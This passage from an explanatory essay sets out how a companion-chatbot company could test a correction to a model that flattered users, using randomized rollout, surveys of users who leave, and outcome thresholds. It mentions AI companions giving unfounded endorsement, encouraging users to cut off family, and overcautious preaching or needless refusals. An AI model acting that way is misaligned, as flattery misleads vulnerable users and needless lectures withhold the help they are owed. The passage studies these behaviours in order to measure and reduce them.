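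All these scores measure what the model writes, so a user could become more dependent on ChatGPT even if every reply follows the rules, and a curt model could get a perfect score. OpenAI also writes the policy, builds the test and runs the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a useful check, reporting that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats.

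Companions need a check like this because a reply that discourages dependence can easily turn into a lecture. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". Someone with close friends might find this kind, but a user who has nobody might hear it as a reproach, especially if it is repeated.

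### Following users for several months

To find out whether a correction helps people, a company has to ask them, starting before the change. The trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI is a useful model. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes surveys at the start, every day, every week and at the end of the 28 days. A companion company would need to follow users for longer and ask fewer questions, because few people will fill in a daily form for half a year.

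Paul's company would also need a comparison group. It could ask for volunteers and move a random half of them to the corrected companion on 1 April and the rest on 1 May. During April, any difference between the groups beyond chance would be due to the correction. With about 1,600 people in each group, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations. Both groups would already have the block on replies that encourage users to cut people off, so the trial would delay only the milder part of the correction. After 1 May, both groups would have the corrected companion, so later changes would be harder to explain.

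The company must also keep surveying people who leave, because average well-being among current users can rise even when nobody feels better. Suppose 10,000 users rate their well-being at 6.0 out of 10 on average, and the correction drives away 1,000 whose average is 3.0. The average among those who stay is then about 6.3, although nobody's well-being has improved.

Some of those who leave will move to other companions, but the company's own records won't show where they went, and public posts are a poor substitute. Only 2 percent of the posts in Yiwen Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Lai also found few stories of people moving elsewhere. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, but people who had settled in with another companion also had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o. The company could instead ask people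 who cancel for permission to contact them, and later ask what they use now and whether it has ever encouraged something dangerous.

### Outcomes to track

The company should set its limits in advance, as with the tests before release, and show them to someone outside the company. The limits below are invented examples for Paul's companion.

| Outcome | Measure | Result that should prompt action |
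|---|---|---|
| Unfounded endorsement, the target trait | Repeat the tests with two-sided quarrels every month and after every model update | Revise if the rate rises above a quarter of what it was before the correction |
| Coldness | Ask a random sample of users whether their last conversation felt kind | Revise if the share saying yes is 5 points lower than among users still waiting for the correction |
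| Preaching | Count unrequested warnings, hotline numbers and advice to see other people in conversations with no sign of risk | Revise if they are twice as common as before |
| Users' welfare | Survey loneliness, distress and time with other people before the change and after one, three and six months, including people who leave | Pause the release if corrected users do worse by 0.1 standard deviations, and reverse it if a review of individual cases links the new version to a rise in serious crises |
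| Moves to riskier services | Contact people one and three months after they cancel | Revise, and offer the old version for longer, if more than a tenth have moved to a companion with weaker crisis safeguards |

Most of these results are reasons to revise the correction rather than reverse it, because reversing it would bring the flattery back. Reversal makes sense only if the new version is doing more harm than the old one did. Even then, Paul's company could restore the old model and keep the block on replies that encourage people to cut off their families.
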